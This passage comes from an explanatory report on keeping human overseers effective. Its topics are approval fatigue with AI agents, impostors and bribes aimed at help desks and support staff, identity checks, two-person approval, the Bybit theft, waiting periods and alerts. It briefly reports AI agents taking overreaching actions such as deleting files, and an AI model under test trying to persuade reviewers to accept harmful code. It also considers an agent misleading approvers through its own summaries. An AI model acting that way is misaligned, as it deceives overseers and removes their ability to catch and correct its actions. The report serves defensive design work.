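The first group approved 94% of the necessary actions and 40% of the overreaching ones. An approval therefore multiplied the odds that an action belonged to the task by only 94 ÷ 40, or about 2.4. Thirty of the 34 people let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, which they hadn't asked for but may not have minded. Without that action, the approval rate for overreaching actions falls to 32%. But 12 of the 34 also let the agent permanently delete an old work timesheet.

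The number of prompts does not seem to have been the main problem. The second group had fewer prompts than the first, and seven in ten of those deserved a refusal. Its members spent about 12 seconds on each prompt, compared with 8 in the first group, but still approved slightly more of the overreaching actions. The third group chose "ask" for 114 of its 140 rules, so most decisions came back to its members, who approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions they saw. All three groups reported a high degree of control.

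The comparison has weaknesses. The designs differed in several ways, and members of the third group saw only the prompts that their own rules produced. Yan also recruited some of that group later to even up the numbers. A session of about 11 minutes may be too short to tire anybody. The experiment therefore shows that people can approve too much before fatigue has had much time to set in, but it doesn't refute approval fatigue.

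Software developers may face hundreds of approval prompts in one session. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that gaps in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had set the agent to act without asking, and in 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files (some involved both). The reports leave out prompts that led someone to stop a harmful action, but they do suggest that users switch prompts off because answering hundreds of questions they can't judge takes time and gives them little protection.

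If a worker on the wholesaler's desk had an hour a day for prompts, they could spend three minutes on each of 20 prompts, but only nine seconds on each of 400. Nine seconds is enough to read an amount and a name, but not to find out whether a supplier really changed its bank.

Designers may mistake hurried approvals for trust. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, argues that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than greater trust in the agent. A company that relaxed its controls because workers always approve a certain action might be basing that decision on their fatigue rather than their judgement. Some coding tools also let a user grant permission for the whole session, so one careless approval can cover many later actions.

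Even an alert overseer may lack the information needed to judge an agent's action because, as *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out, that information may lie outside the action itself. The payment to a supplier looks ordinary on its own, and only the earlier change of bank details makes it suspicious. Fewer prompts would give the worker more time to look at the payment but would not show them the earlier change.

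### Honest errors and deliberate deception

None of these experiments measures how well an overseer resists someone trying to obtain a particular decision. Chanda and colleagues' physicians faced the AI system's own mistakes. The researchers who planted errors in the ChatGPT advice and the mammogram suggestions came closer to manipulation, but they gained nothing if a reviewer accepted an error. A real deceiver could choose the case, the moment and the supporting evidence, and could try again after a failure. The experimental figures may therefore understate the danger, although a deceiver also risks arousing suspicion that an honest mistake would not.

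In *Accountable partial understanding*, Dykstra (2026) classes attacks on human supervisors' comprehension as one of four kinds of attack on systems that use AI agents. He argues that organisations built their meetings, sign-offs and audits for the speed of human work, and that agents produce more than these procedures can handle. The paper is conceptual and contains no measurements. If he is right, someone who wants a bad action approved may benefit from an overseer's workload without having to lie convincingly.

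The AI system itself may also try to deceive the overseer. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report*, an AI model under test in July 2026 tried to persuade human reviewers to accept harmful code, and a reviewer refused it. The refusal is encouraging, but a single case isn't enough to estimate how often reviewers would refuse.

Better AI systems would make fewer honest errors, but not necessarily fewer deliberate ones. They could even make deception easier, because an overseer who has seen a system give correct advice for months has good reason to stop checking it. In the mammogram experiment, the radiologists had seen only ten correct suggestions before the wrong ones began.

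### The bribed support agents at Coinbase

A bribed overseer may understand the situation and make the wrong decision on purpose. In May 2025 the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase announced that criminals had bribed a group of its overseas support agents to steal customers' account data. The criminals wanted the data to deceive the customers, according to Coinbase's *Protecting Our Customers* (2025), and they demanded a $20 million ransom. Coinbase refused to pay, offered the same sum as a reward for information leading to the criminals' arrest and conviction, and promised to reimburse customers they had tricked into sending money.

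The support agents already had access to the customer-support systems for their work, so they did not need a false identity. A bribed worker passes an identity check as often as an honest one, so passing the check is not evidence that a worker is honest.

Coinbase's chief executive said, in a statement that the law firm Silver Miller transcribed, that the attackers had been approaching support agents in search of "a weak link" who would take a bribe. Like the impostor in the Marks and Spencer chairman's account, they could fail with most of the staff and still succeed. But a worker who refuses a bribe knows that someone is trying to buy access, whereas a worker who turns away an impostor may think the caller was a forgetful colleague. The company benefits from that knowledge only if workers can report the offer easily and without fear of coming under suspicion.

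Coinbase wrote in its *Notice of Data Breach*, a letter to affected customers, that its monitoring had detected a small number of individuals who improperly accessed customer information and might have shared it. Such monitoring examines what people do after they sign in, so it can catch a genuine employee misusing their access. It works only if the company can tell improper access from ordinary work, and in this case some of the data may have left the company before anyone acted.

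The limits on the agents' access also mattered. According to Fortune (2025), Coinbase reported that the theft exposed no passwords, private keys or funds, although the data could help criminals pose as Coinbase staff. The agents sold information and did not approve anything, so the case is only indirect evidence about overrides. Still, a worker who can grant a safeguard exemption has more to sell than one who can read an address, and criminals can afford to offer more for it. Limiting what one overseer can grant alone makes that person less worth bribing, and two-person approval would force criminals to corrupt or deceive a second person.

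Outsourcing makes it harder to say who should have prevented the theft. Fortune reported that Coinbase customers had filed a class action accusing TaskUs, an outsourcing contractor, of negligence in protecting their data. TaskUs said the claims had no merit. A person familiar with the incident told Fortune that the hackers had also targeted other outsourcing companies, sometimes successfully. A company that lets a contractor's staff handle override requests therefore depends on how that contractor hires, pays and supervises them.

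### How much training helps

Ditz and colleagues recommend training overseers to recognise manipulation, through simulated phishing messages and role play, and to withstand threats and bribes. They do not measure the training's benefit, and they leave evaluating common countermeasures in human oversight to future research.

All 44 physicians in the Pakistan trial had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered the abilities of language models, how to write prompts, and how to evaluate the output critically. The planted errors still lowered their scores by 14 points. Many of the overseers covered by Article 14 of the EU AI Act will probably get less training.

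The trial shows that this amount of training did not make physicians immune to being misled. It doesn't show whether the course helped, because every participant had taken it. Untrained physicians might have lost 14 points or 30.

The mammogram study offers indirect evidence of how much training could help. Wrong suggestions lowered accuracy by about 60 percentage points among inexperienced readers and about 37 among very experienced ones. If experience explains the whole difference, years of practice removed less than two-fifths of the loss. A short course would probably achieve less, unless it trained people specifically to disagree with a machine, which ordinary practice may not do.

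Educators are also trying shorter courses. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot in which second-year medical students heard a lecture on what AI can and cannot do before working with a chatbot. The paper notes that there is still little empirical research on automation bias at this stage of training.

A fair test of training has to count both how often people reject correct advice and how often they accept wrong advice. Chanda and colleagues found that physicians adopted correct advice in 64.3% of cases where they had initially been wrong, and resisted wrong advice in 64.6% of cases where they had initially been right. A course that taught them to distrust every suggestion would raise the second figure but lower the first.

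Training also isn't enough on its own, because a worker who has learned to look for changed bank details still needs software that displays them and enough time to read them. It has a different limit with bribery, since someone who takes money to release a payment already knows that it is wrong. An anti-bribery course probably does more for that person's colleagues, who learn how to recognize an attempted bribe and whom to tell about it.

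## Identity checks that staff cannot waive

Training helps only if the worker applies it on the call that matters. A company can avoid relying on the worker for the identity check by having software determine whether the evidence is good enough. On the food wholesaler's operations desk, the button that releases a held payment would stay disabled until the duty manager had proved who he was, even if the worker felt sure of the caller.

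The worker would still decide whether the payment was justified. He would lose only the power to skip the identity check. Workers at Tracfone and US Mobile skipped such checks, and Clorox says workers at Cognizant did too.

### From the call to the button

The wholesaler could arrange the check like this:

1. The worker enters the name the caller gives and the action he wants. The screen shows nothing else about the account.
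2. The software selects the evidence required, based on how much damage the action could do and what the named person registered earlier. The worker can't choose an easier kind.
3. The software asks the named person for proof directly, for example through a prompt that he answers with his security key.
4. The software compares the response with its records. The worker sees whether the caller passed, but never the correct answer.
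5. After a pass, the button works for that one action, for a few minutes.
6. The worker decides whether the request is reasonable and grants or refuses it.
7. After a failure, the button stays disabled and the software records the attempt where other workers will see it. The caller can use a slower route that requires evidence at least as strong.

The system that moves the money must itself reject any command that arrives without a recently passed identity check for the same action. If the only safeguard is a greyed-out button on the worker's screen, someone with another tool could send the command directly.

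ChatGPT has an optional setting of this kind, called Advanced Account Security. OpenAI tells users that while it is on, support staff cannot reset the password, remove the setting, or add or remove sign-in methods to restore routine access. Staff can only explain the recovery options, so an impostor cannot get into an account by winning their sympathy, but they also cannot help an owner who has lost every key get back in.

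Blocking a reset made without an identity check is also easier than spotting one afterwards. The Center for Internet Security's *Vishing*, a paper on deception by phone, points out that when a deceived help-desk worker resets a second factor, security tools record it as normal work by an authorised employee. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security lists resets approved without enhanced verification among the signs that an impostor has used a help desk, but by the time an investigator finds one in the logs, the impostor may already have access.

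Even when desk workers cannot waive the check, administrators who can edit registered phone numbers or switch the check off for maintenance can still get around it. But a company probably has far fewer of these administrators than desk workers, and it can require a separate, strict check before they make these changes.

### Ranking the evidence

A weak check achieves little, even when software enforces it strictly. In 2019 T-Mobile's staff applied their check and still admitted every test caller. Evidence of identity is weaker if an outsider can look it up, create it, copy it, or talk the owner into handing it over. The table lists types of evidence roughly from weakest to strongest.

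| Evidence | Look it up? | Create it? | Copy it? | Talk the owner out of it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account history, such as the last invoice | Sometimes | Often | Yes, once known | Yes |
| Personal facts, such as a date of birth | Often | No | Yes, once known | Yes |
| Voice or face on a call | Recordings are often public | No | Yes, with AI tools | Seldom necessary |
| One-time code | No | No | By taking over the phone number | Yes |
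| Call to a registered number | No | No | By taking over the phone number | Harder, because the owner hears the request |
| Phishing-resistant credential | No | No | Not if it stays in hardware | No |
| Appearance in person | No | Only with forged documents | Only with a lookalike | No |

Impostors can pass checks based on personal facts, even facts that seem internal to the company. *Social Engineering Attacks Targeting IT Help Desks in the Health Sector* (2024), from the US health department's cybersecurity centre, HC3, describes callers who gave the last four digits of an employee's social security number and a corporate ID number. They said their phone was broken, and the help desk registered a new device for them. Google Cloud, whose Mandiant unit investigates break-ins, advises help desks to reject requests supported only by an employee ID, a social security number or a manager's name.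 Clorox's fallback check, a username and the manager's name, would not have met that standard.

NIST forbids services from authenticating people by comparing voices. It allows other biometrics, such as faces and fingerprints, only together with a physical device, partly because biometrics are not secret. It allows a biometric system to match the wrong person at most once in 10,000 comparisons, but that rate applies to strangers who make no effort to imitate the owner, so it doesn't measure how the system would handle a good deepfake.

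According to HC3, some hospitals require employees to come to the IT desk in person for a reset. This stops an impostor who works from another country and puts a local one at risk of arrest. The check is weaker where staff don't know the visitor and can't judge an identity document, and it is useless to a company whose duty manager is 300 kilometres away.

### What Google measured

Google's sign-in records allow a partial test of this ranking. When a sign-in looks suspicious, Google asks for further proof, which it calls a challenge. *Evaluating Login Challenges as a Defense Against Account Takeover* (Doerfler, Marincenko and colleagues, 2019) examined more than 350,000 challenges that Google gave hijackers in early 2018. About 300,000 went to automated programs, 50,867 to phishers who already had the owner's password, and 453 to attackers targeting particular victims. The paper also examined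 1.2 million challenges given to people who were probably the real owners.

The table shows results for six kinds of evidence. The owners were signing in from an unfamiliar device and network, as a hijacker would. The last column is the owners' pass rate divided by the phishers', as in the earlier table of security questions.

| Evidence requested | Phishing attempts stopped | Targeted attempts stopped | Owners who passed | Effect of a pass on the odds |
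|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt on a registered phone | 99% | 90% | 38% | × 38 |
| Code texted to a registered phone | 96% | 76% | 62% | × 16 |
| Answer to a security question | 93% | too few cases | 48% | × 7 |
| Backup email address | 68% | 79% | 66% | × 2 |
| Registered phone number | 26% | 50% | 65% | × 0.9 |
| Place of last sign-in | 10% | too few cases | 77% | × 0.9 |

Phishers could name the owner's phone number or last sign-in location more often than owners, so a correct answer made it slightly less likely that the person was the owner. The researchers believe the phishers had asked for these details on the same fake page that collected the password. Security questions worked better because many victims could not remember the answer when the fake page asked for it.

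The prompt did better than the texted code, although both depend on the same phone. Doerfler and colleagues think this is because the prompt shows the device type and location of whoever is trying to sign in, whereas a text message contains only a code. Some attackers may also have taken over the phone number, which gives them the text messages but not the prompts.

These figures have several weaknesses. An attempt counts as stopped even if the hijacker gave up or never tried to answer, and some automated programs may only have been testing passwords. For targeted attacks, the figures for the backup address and the phone number have error margins of 20 points or more. Google chose each challenge based on what the owner had registered, so people with a registered phone may have differed in other ways from people without one. The study also tested only checks enforced by software, with no clerk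 involved, so a desk that lets workers make exceptions should expect worse results.

### How a phishing-resistant credential works

When the duty manager registers a security key with the staff portal, the key generates two linked numbers. The private one never leaves the device, and the portal stores the public one. Signing in then takes four steps:

1. The portal sends a random number that it has never used before.
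2. The browser passes this number to the key, along with the address of the site it is actually connected to.
3. The key finds the private number it created for that address and uses it to sign the random number.
4. The portal checks the signature with the public number.

If the manager follows a link to an imitation of the portal, the key has no private number for that address, so it produces nothing that the impostor could pass on to the real site. This protects the manager even if they don't notice the misspelt address. NIST defines phishing resistance as protection that does not rely on the user's vigilance. A one-time code is not phishing-resistant, because the person who reads it can type it anywhere. Twitter's intruders in 2020 relied on a similar weakness.

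The method described here, which the WebAuthn standard uses, ties the credential to the site's name. NIST also recognises a method that ties the signature to the particular encrypted connection, as US government identity cards do. NIST considers this second method more secure because it still works if an impostor fraudulently obtains a certificate for the genuine site's name.

Evidence from real attacks is encouraging but limited. In the study by Doerfler and colleagues, security keys stopped every phishing attempt, but the sample was so small that the margin of error was 28 percentage points. Security keys also stopped both of the targeted attackers who encountered one. The stronger argument for security keys is their design, which gives the owner nothing to read out to an attacker.

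Some of these credentials, often called passkeys, sync to the owner's other devices through a cloud account. This makes losing a phone much less of a problem, but whoever recovers the cloud account may get the passkeys too. A hardware key avoids that risk, but losing it is a problem again because its credentials aren't copied to other devices.

OpenAI has applied this distinction to a safeguard exemption. Its Trusted Access for Cyber programme gives vetted security specialists models with fewer restrictions, so anyone who took over a member's account would get them too. OpenAI announced in *Advanced Account Security* that, from 1 June 2026, individual members using the most permissive models would have to turn on the setting of that name, with either a hardware key or a software passkey. According to the FIDO Alliance's *OpenAI will gate its most capable cyber models*, they needed a hardware-backed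 passkey from 1 September, and a member without one falls back to the default models. The refusal is therefore automatic, and the member can still use the ordinary service with its usual safeguards.

Under the June rule, organisations could instead attest that their own sign-on was phishing-resistant, which means OpenAI has to take their word for it. Forrester's *OpenAI Makes Hardware Passkeys Mandatory For Its Highest-End Cyber Model* warns customers that the hardware requirement prevents them from fully automating their use of the service through API keys, the credentials that programs use.

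This kind of credential proves who signed in, but not that the person wants a particular payment released. The wholesaler could check this by requiring the manager to touch his key again for each override, after the screen shows him the amount and the recipient.

### Enrolling a new credential

An impostor who can't use the manager's key may try to register one of his own. The callers in HC3's alert did this by persuading help desks to add a new device.

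NIST's rules also leave a gap when an account owner adds a credential. The owner must sign in at the highest level the account currently supports or the highest level at which the new credential will be used, whichever is lower. If only a password protects the account, that password is enough to add a hardware key. *On NIST SP800-63-4 and the Binding Level of Assurance and account hijack* (Sakimura, 2025) points out that a thief with the password could add his own key and then appear to every connected service as a strongly authenticated user.

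Sakimura proposes that services do one of three things:

- require a sign-in at least as strong as the credential the person wants to add;
- treat the new credential as no stronger than the sign-in that added it;
- repeat the identity proofing at a matching level.

The strict sign-in rule would leave password-only users with no way to upgrade, so a service that adopted it would also need to offer repeated identity proofing. NIST already requires services to notify the account owner through a separate route, and Sakimura accepts this as a partial answer. The notice helps only if the owner reads it before the thief uses the account.

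The move to stronger credentials also gives impostors a believable reason to call. Google Cloud describes callers who pose as IT staff, say the company is making everyone switch to passkeys, and direct employees to a fake enrolment page. Employees who have heard about the new keys expect such a call. The wholesaler could avoid this by handing out keys at work and announcing beforehand that nobody will phone about enrolment.

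### Confirming a request through another channel

Out-of-band confirmation means confirming a request over a separate channel that was registered before the request was made. When someone calls the wholesaler's desk claiming to be the duty manager and asks for €40,000 to be released, the worker hangs up, calls the manager's number in the staff directory, and asks whether he wants the money released. An impostor who can copy the manager's voice perfectly will still fail unless he also controls the manager's phone.

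The contact details have to predate the request, because an impostor can supply his own number. Instagram's recovery tool had this flaw with email addresses. An impostor could also ask to change the registered number, then ask a day later to release the payment. NIST therefore treats a change of phone number as adding a new credential, with the same sign-in requirements. The desk's software should dial the stored number, so that the worker can't use one the caller has read out.

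Google Cloud tells help desks never to reset a password without calling the user back on a known good number. HC3 also recommends calling back, and warns that an impostor may claim to be too busy to take the call. If help desk staff can make an exception for busy people, an impostor can use that excuse to avoid the check.

A return call depends on the phone carrier, so a SIM swap defeats it. NIST advises services to look for a recent SIM change or number transfer before they send a code by phone, and a help desk could do the same before it calls. Email is a poor substitute, because an impostor who is already reading the manager's mail would receive the help desk's question and answer it. Another guide from Google Cloud accepts a known corporate email address for confirming sensitive requests, but NIST does not allow email for out-of-band authentication, because a password alone may open the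 mailbox.

The confirmation should also state what the person is confirming. A message that reads "Release €40,000 to a new account?" gives the real manager a reason to object that a six-digit number alone does not. Doerfler and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers persuaded 50% of participants to hand over a code they had received by text message. Only 8% did so when the message included a clearer warning. NIST no longer accepts prompts that users can approve without copying a code between the two channels, because some people who receive repeated prompts approve one just to stop them.

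### When the caller claims to be the help desk

An employee who gets a call from someone claiming to be from IT has to verify the caller's identity, usually without any software to help. *Scattered Spider* (2023), an advisory from the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA that they and partner agencies updated in July 2025, describes a criminal group whose members have posed as help-desk staff to employees and as employees to help desks.

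A shared password is a weak identity check between employees and the help desk, because whoever says it first reveals it to someone who may be an impostor. A fake help desk can learn it from an employee and use it on the real help desk, and a fake employee can learn it if the help desk says it first.

Calling back avoids this problem. The employee hangs up and rings the desk on the number printed on his staff card, and the desk checks whether one of its workers opened a case. The desk could also post a message in the staff portal, which the employee opens with his own credential. Neither check works if the employee uses a link or number provided by the caller. The company should also promise that its help desk will never ask for a password or code, so that employees can recognise anyone who does as an impostor.

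Requests from contractors and suppliers need a similar rule. SecurityWeek reports that Mandiant advises help desks to give no access or information during an incoming call about such a request, and to contact the supplier's designated account manager independently. This delays a genuine supplier by perhaps a quarter of an hour.

### Hiding answers and counting failures

Impostors may learn how a help desk works before they ask it for access. According to the FBI and CISA, members of Scattered Spider first call to find out what a password reset requires, then make more calls to collect those details about a particular employee, and only then ask for the reset. Because the steps are spread across several calls, each worker may hear only a question that seems harmless.

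Software can make the early calls less useful by hiding account data until the caller passes the identity check, as the FCC now requires of US carriers. Staff can also give the same reply to every caller who fails, without revealing which answer was wrong.

The software should count failures for each account, regardless of which worker takes the call. NIST allows at most 100 consecutive failures before a service must disable the credential, and issuing a new code does not reset the count. A telephone desk could set a much lower limit, since few genuine employees fail three times in a day.

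Failing an identity check should also never lead to an easier question, as it did in the calls that Lee and colleagues made to phone carriers. At Google, a person who fails a challenge cannot then choose a weaker class of challenge, so some genuine users have to wait until they are back at a familiar device or network.

Strict limits on failed attempts let outsiders lock out the real owner by failing on purpose. NIST suggests making people wait between attempts, from 30 seconds up to an hour as failures mount, instead of blocking them at once. The wholesaler could also close only the telephone route after repeated failures and leave the manager's security key working, so that the manager could still sign in even if an impostor got the telephone route closed.

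### What official guidance asks of help desks

Government agencies agree that help desks need better checks, but many leave the details to each organisation. In May 2025, after the attacks on British retailers, Ellison and Whitehouse's *Incidents impacting retailers* set out advice from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). It urged organisations to review how help desks authenticate staff before resetting passwords, especially for accounts with extra privileges, but did not specify what evidence a desk should accept.

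The FBI and CISA advisory recommends phishing-resistant sign-in for all services where possible, particularly email, VPNs and critical systems, along with training against deceptive calls. Its mitigations do not include a procedure for verifying a caller's identity. A company could follow all the sign-in advice and still let its help desk replace a phishing-resistant credential for any caller with the right personal details.

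In *Attack on the helpdesk*, New Zealand's NCSC tells organisations to define what information staff need before they reveal sensitive data or reset access, and what staff should do when a caller can't provide it. Many procedures probably fail at the second step, because a worker with no instructions for a failed check has to improvise while the caller pleads.

Google Cloud gives the most detailed instructions. Besides the return call, it recommends a live video call in which the employee holds a government identity document next to his face, and approval from the manager the company has on record. The video step relies on a worker judging a face and a document through a camera, the kind of evidence that misled Arup's employee in 2024. Software can require the worker to record that he compared them, but it can't ensure that he did so carefully. The return call and the manager's approval don't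 depend on how convincing the caller looks.

None of this guidance reports how many impostors or genuine employees each step turns away. Investigators' experience and the logic of the design are reasonable grounds for adopting it, but a company that does so will have to measure the effects itself.

### The genuine people a strict check refuses

Suppose an organisation receives 10,000 override requests a year, ten of them from impostors. Its identity check stops 90% of impostors and wrongly refuses 2% of genuine requesters.

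| | Impostors | Genuine requesters |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 10 | 9,990 |
| Passed | 1 | about 9,790 |
| Refused | 9 | about 200 |

The check admits one impostor and turns away about 200 genuine people, or about 22 for every impostor it stops. If each person wrongly turned away loses four hours of work at $50 an hour, as in the earlier help-desk example, the check costs about $40,000 a year in lost work, or $4,400 per impostor stopped. That is worth paying to prevent a theft of €50,000, but not one of €500.

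Staff will see these refusals differently. About 96% of the people they refuse are genuine, and many will be angry, so workers will want permission to make exceptions. Suppose they get it, and use it to rescue 90% of the genuine people refused. If six of the nine refused impostors also talk their way through, false refusals fall from 200 to 20, but the number of impostors admitted rises from one to seven. The exceptions have undone two-thirds of the check's work. (All these rates are invented.)

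The false refusal rate may be higher than 2%. Of the sign-ins that Google challenged on unfamiliar devices, only 48% succeeded in the same session, though some of the failed attempts were probably by hijackers. About 97% of users who failed a challenge got in within a week. When Google sent a code to a backup email address, only 5% of these users passed, mostly because the rest gave up. Access within a week would be too late for the wholesaler, whose cold store is warming up on a Friday evening.

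Habit makes a large difference. Among people who already used two-factor authentication on familiar devices or networks, 88% of sign-ins succeeded in the same session. Even they passed only 67% of security-key challenges and 75–82% of phone challenges, so a company can't assume its overseers always have the right device with them.

Strict checks are also harder to pass for some employees, such as those who have no smartphone, work where there is no signal, or lack a current identity document. NIST requires services to offer an alternative to phone-based codes and to biometrics. An impostor can also claim to have no phone, so the alternatives need to be as hard for him to pass as the normal check. Spare security keys, a visit to the nearest office, or a manager who knows the employee and confirms his identity on a registered number can all meet that standard, but the company has to prepare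 for each.

The wholesaler could prepare for the worst case by authorising three duty managers, each with his own key. If one of them lost his key on Friday evening, the desk could refuse him and ring another manager.

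## Second approvers, delays, alerts and reversal

Suppose a thief gets past the food wholesaler's identity check and the worker on the desk believes the story about the cold store. The company can still avoid the loss if a second person refuses the request, if the real duty manager hears about it in time, or if somebody can reverse the payment. All of these defences make genuine requests slower or more expensive, so a company has to choose which overrides justify them.

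### Two approvers, and what the second one adds

Under two-person approval, an action goes ahead only after two authorised people approve it. In banks, one employee typically enters a large payment and another releases it, and some vaults open only when two people each supply half the combination. In a US Minuteman missile launch centre, two officers must turn their launch switches at the same moment, and the switches are too far apart for one person to reach both. The US rules for handling nuclear weapons also require each person to know the task well enough to notice if the other does something wrong.

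These arrangements mainly guard against one person who is dishonest, reckless or under threat. According to EPIC's *Comments on Report and Order and Further Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2024), AT&T failed to notice more than two dozen unauthorised SIM swaps that a single employee made in one month. If every swap had needed a colleague's approval, that employee would have had to recruit an accomplice or deceive a colleague more than two dozen times. A second approver is less of an obstacle to an impostor, who can tell both approvers the same lie.

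If each approver passes 10% of impostors and they judge independently, together they pass 10% of 10%, or 1%. But the second approver may simply copy. Let *p* be the share of impostors that each approver passes when judging alone, and *c* the share of cases in which the second copies the first's approval. Then:

share of impostors passed = *p* × [*c* + (1 − *c*) × *p*]

With *p* at 10% and *c* at 80%, this gives 0.1 × (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1), or 8.2%. The table also shows the effect on genuine requesters, assuming that each approver wrongly refuses 2% of them. All the rates are invented.

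| How often the second approver copies an approval | Impostors passed | Genuine requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 1.0% | 4.0% |
| 20% of the time | 2.8% | 3.6% |
| 50% of the time | 5.5% | 3.0% |
| 80% of the time | 8.2% | 2.4% |
| Always | 10.0% | 2.0% |

If the second approver copies the first 80% of the time, the company pays two people but gets a fifth of the protection it expected. It may not notice, because copying also makes approvals faster and reduces complaints from genuine requesters. A third approver who copies the second as often would lower the figure only to 6.7%, which is far worse than with two approvers who decide independently.

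Approvers who decide separately can also fail together if they are shown the same forgery. Suppose 8% of impostors bring a forgery good enough to fool anybody, and each approver passes about 2% of the rest. One approver then passes about 10% of impostors. Requiring two approvers lowers that to just over 8%, and requiring a hundred would still let 8% through.

To make the approvals independent, the wholesaler would need to give the two people different evidence. One could ring the duty manager on his registered number while the other asks the refrigeration firm, on a number from its contract, whether it has sent anyone to the cold store. The two should also report to different managers, since a junior worker is unlikely to refuse what her boss has just approved. The software should hide each person's decision until both have entered one. The EU AI Act's two-person rule for biometric matches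 does not require different managers.

In 2023 the FCC declined to require carriers to have two employees sign off on every SIM change, though it thought this could protect accounts and encouraged carriers to do it where appropriate. AT&T had persuaded it that the rule would be a significant burden on genuine customers and might not prevent most fraud. That doubt is reasonable if the second employee would only see the first one's notes about the caller. But the burden depends on how many requests the rule covers. If a second worker spent ten minutes on each of 10,000 override requests a year, the reviews would take about 1,700 hours, compared with about 33 hours if the rule covered only the 200 most dangerous requests.

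### Three signers and one false screen at Bybit

On 21 February 2025, thieves took more than $1.4 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit, the largest such theft recorded up to then. Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025) explain in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* that Bybit's wallet moved funds only after at least three authorised people had signed. The signers used a website run by the wallet's supplier, Safe{Wallet}, to see what they were approving.

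The thieves, whom investigators identified as North Korea's Lazarus group, had compromised a Safe{Wallet} developer's computer and altered the site. According to Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist*, they worked during the developer's normal hours to avoid notice. The site still behaved normally for other users, but when a Bybit signer approved what looked like a routine transfer, the site substituted an instruction that gave the thieves control of the wallet. Rivas and colleagues infer from the altered code that the later signers also saw the transfer they expected.

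The signers' hardware devices should have supplied independent evidence, because a device receives the instruction it is about to sign. But the altered instruction was hard to read, and it looked similar to one Bybit had legitimately approved the month before. Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* reports that the signers approved the altered instruction without checking its full details on the device.

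The right people signed with the right devices, so a stronger identity check would not have helped. More signers would not have helped either if they had all trusted the same website. In effect, the three signers did not decide independently, and all approved what the thieves had chosen.

Rivas and colleagues suggest several changes that might have prevented the theft:

- Devices that display instructions clearly would have let signers check them even if their own laptops were compromised, although current display standards still cannot make the most complex instructions readable.
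- A simpler wallet, able to make only the kinds of transfer that Bybit needed, would have had no way to carry out the thieves' instruction.
- An internal service could have compared each signed transaction with Bybit's policies, without relying on anyone to read it.

Safe{Wallet} has since added a check that each signature matches the transaction submitted with it.

An AI agent could put its overseers in the same position without any intruder. If the wholesaler's two approvers both read a summary the agent wrote, an error or deception in it misleads both. At least one approver needs to take the recipient and bank details from a source the agent cannot change.

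### Waiting for the real owner to object

A waiting period gives the real owner time to object. It produces no evidence by itself, so it works only if the owner hears about the request before the wait ends and can reach someone with the power to cancel it.

When fraud is rare, a waiting period delays many genuine customers for each fraud it prevents. If one in 1,000 SIM-swap requests were fraudulent, and 90% of owners saw a warning and objected within 24 hours (both figures are invented), a 24-hour wait would prevent about nine frauds in every 10,000 requests and delay 9,990 genuine customers by a day. Many of them would be upgrading a working phone, but some would have no service until the wait ended.

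In the US, the main argument against a compulsory wait came from CTIA, the wireless industry's trade association, which told the FCC that someone with a broken or lost phone would be unable to contact friends or call emergency services for a full day. The FCC declined to require a 24-hour delay, either for all SIM changes or only after failed identity checks, as Lee and colleagues had recommended. Carriers may still impose one when they think it necessary to prevent fraud.

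EPIC argued that instant swaps favour criminals, who can get into a victim's accounts within minutes. It proposed a 24-hour wait that the customer could end immediately by approving the change in an email. If 80% of genuine customers did so, the number waiting the full day in the example above would fall from 9,990 to about 2,000. The full wait would then affect mainly impostors and people who cannot get into their email. An impostor who has taken over the mailbox could also end the wait, so the scheme depends on how well the customer protects that account. EPIC noted that the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel that investigated major security incidents, had also recommended a waiting period.

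A delay does the most harm when the damage grows by the hour. If the request about the cold store is genuine, waiting 24 hours spoils the stock that the payment was meant to save. An engineer who wants to stop a malfunctioning AI system should not have to wait at all. If shutting the system down is safe, the company can let the stop take effect immediately and apply any delay to the restart.

If criminals apply for a safeguard exemption in the name of a real security firm, a message to that firm may expose them within an hour. If they invent the firm, there is no real firm to warn, and a delay helps only if staff use it to investigate the application.

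Owners can also set a delay in advance with the free lock on SIM changes that the FCC requires carriers to offer. AT&T objected that customers would forget they had set one, and the FCC replied that carriers could send reminders. The FCC did not make locks the default, however, and EPIC doubts that many people will turn them on, citing a 2021 survey in which fewer than a third of respondents had ever frozen their credit records and only 3% had done so after learning of a data breach.

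A lock also shifts the risk to the procedure for removing it. The FCC did not prescribe how customers should unlock an account or require a wait afterwards, so an impostor who gets staff to remove the lock can proceed as if it had never been there. The wholesaler could use the same idea with fewer people to persuade. A duty manager going on holiday could suspend his power to release payments until he returned to the office, so that no call in his name would release any money.

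### Alerts, and who should receive them

An alert fails if the impostor receives it, so it has to go to contact details that the request does not change. It should also go to any address replaced in the previous few weeks, because an impostor may change the contact details first and make the valuable request later.

The FCC deals with this partly by requiring carriers to notify customers before moving their number, while their phone still works. If the caller says the phone is lost, the carrier can use an email address or a backup number already on file. AT&T wanted to send alerts only for risky requests, and argued that customers would start ignoring alerts if they got one for every request. The FCC answered that people change SIM cards too seldom for that to happen. An AI agent's user, by contrast, may see hundreds of approval prompts a day.

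The rule has a large gap because it sets no minimum time between the alert and the swap. A carrier could send the message and move the number a minute later. An owner who was asleep or driving would then learn of the theft only afterwards. The rule itself was also delayed. The White House budget office approved the outstanding provisions on 15 January 2025, according to the law firm Nelson Mullins, and the notice setting their dates followed 22 months later.

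An alert about a failed identity check could reach the owner earlier, while the impostor is still trying. In the Princeton test calls to T-Mobile, the caller failed two checks before every swap, though only minutes before. At US Mobile, three calls in ten succeeded, so an impostor who kept calling would have a 70% chance of failing at least once before succeeding.

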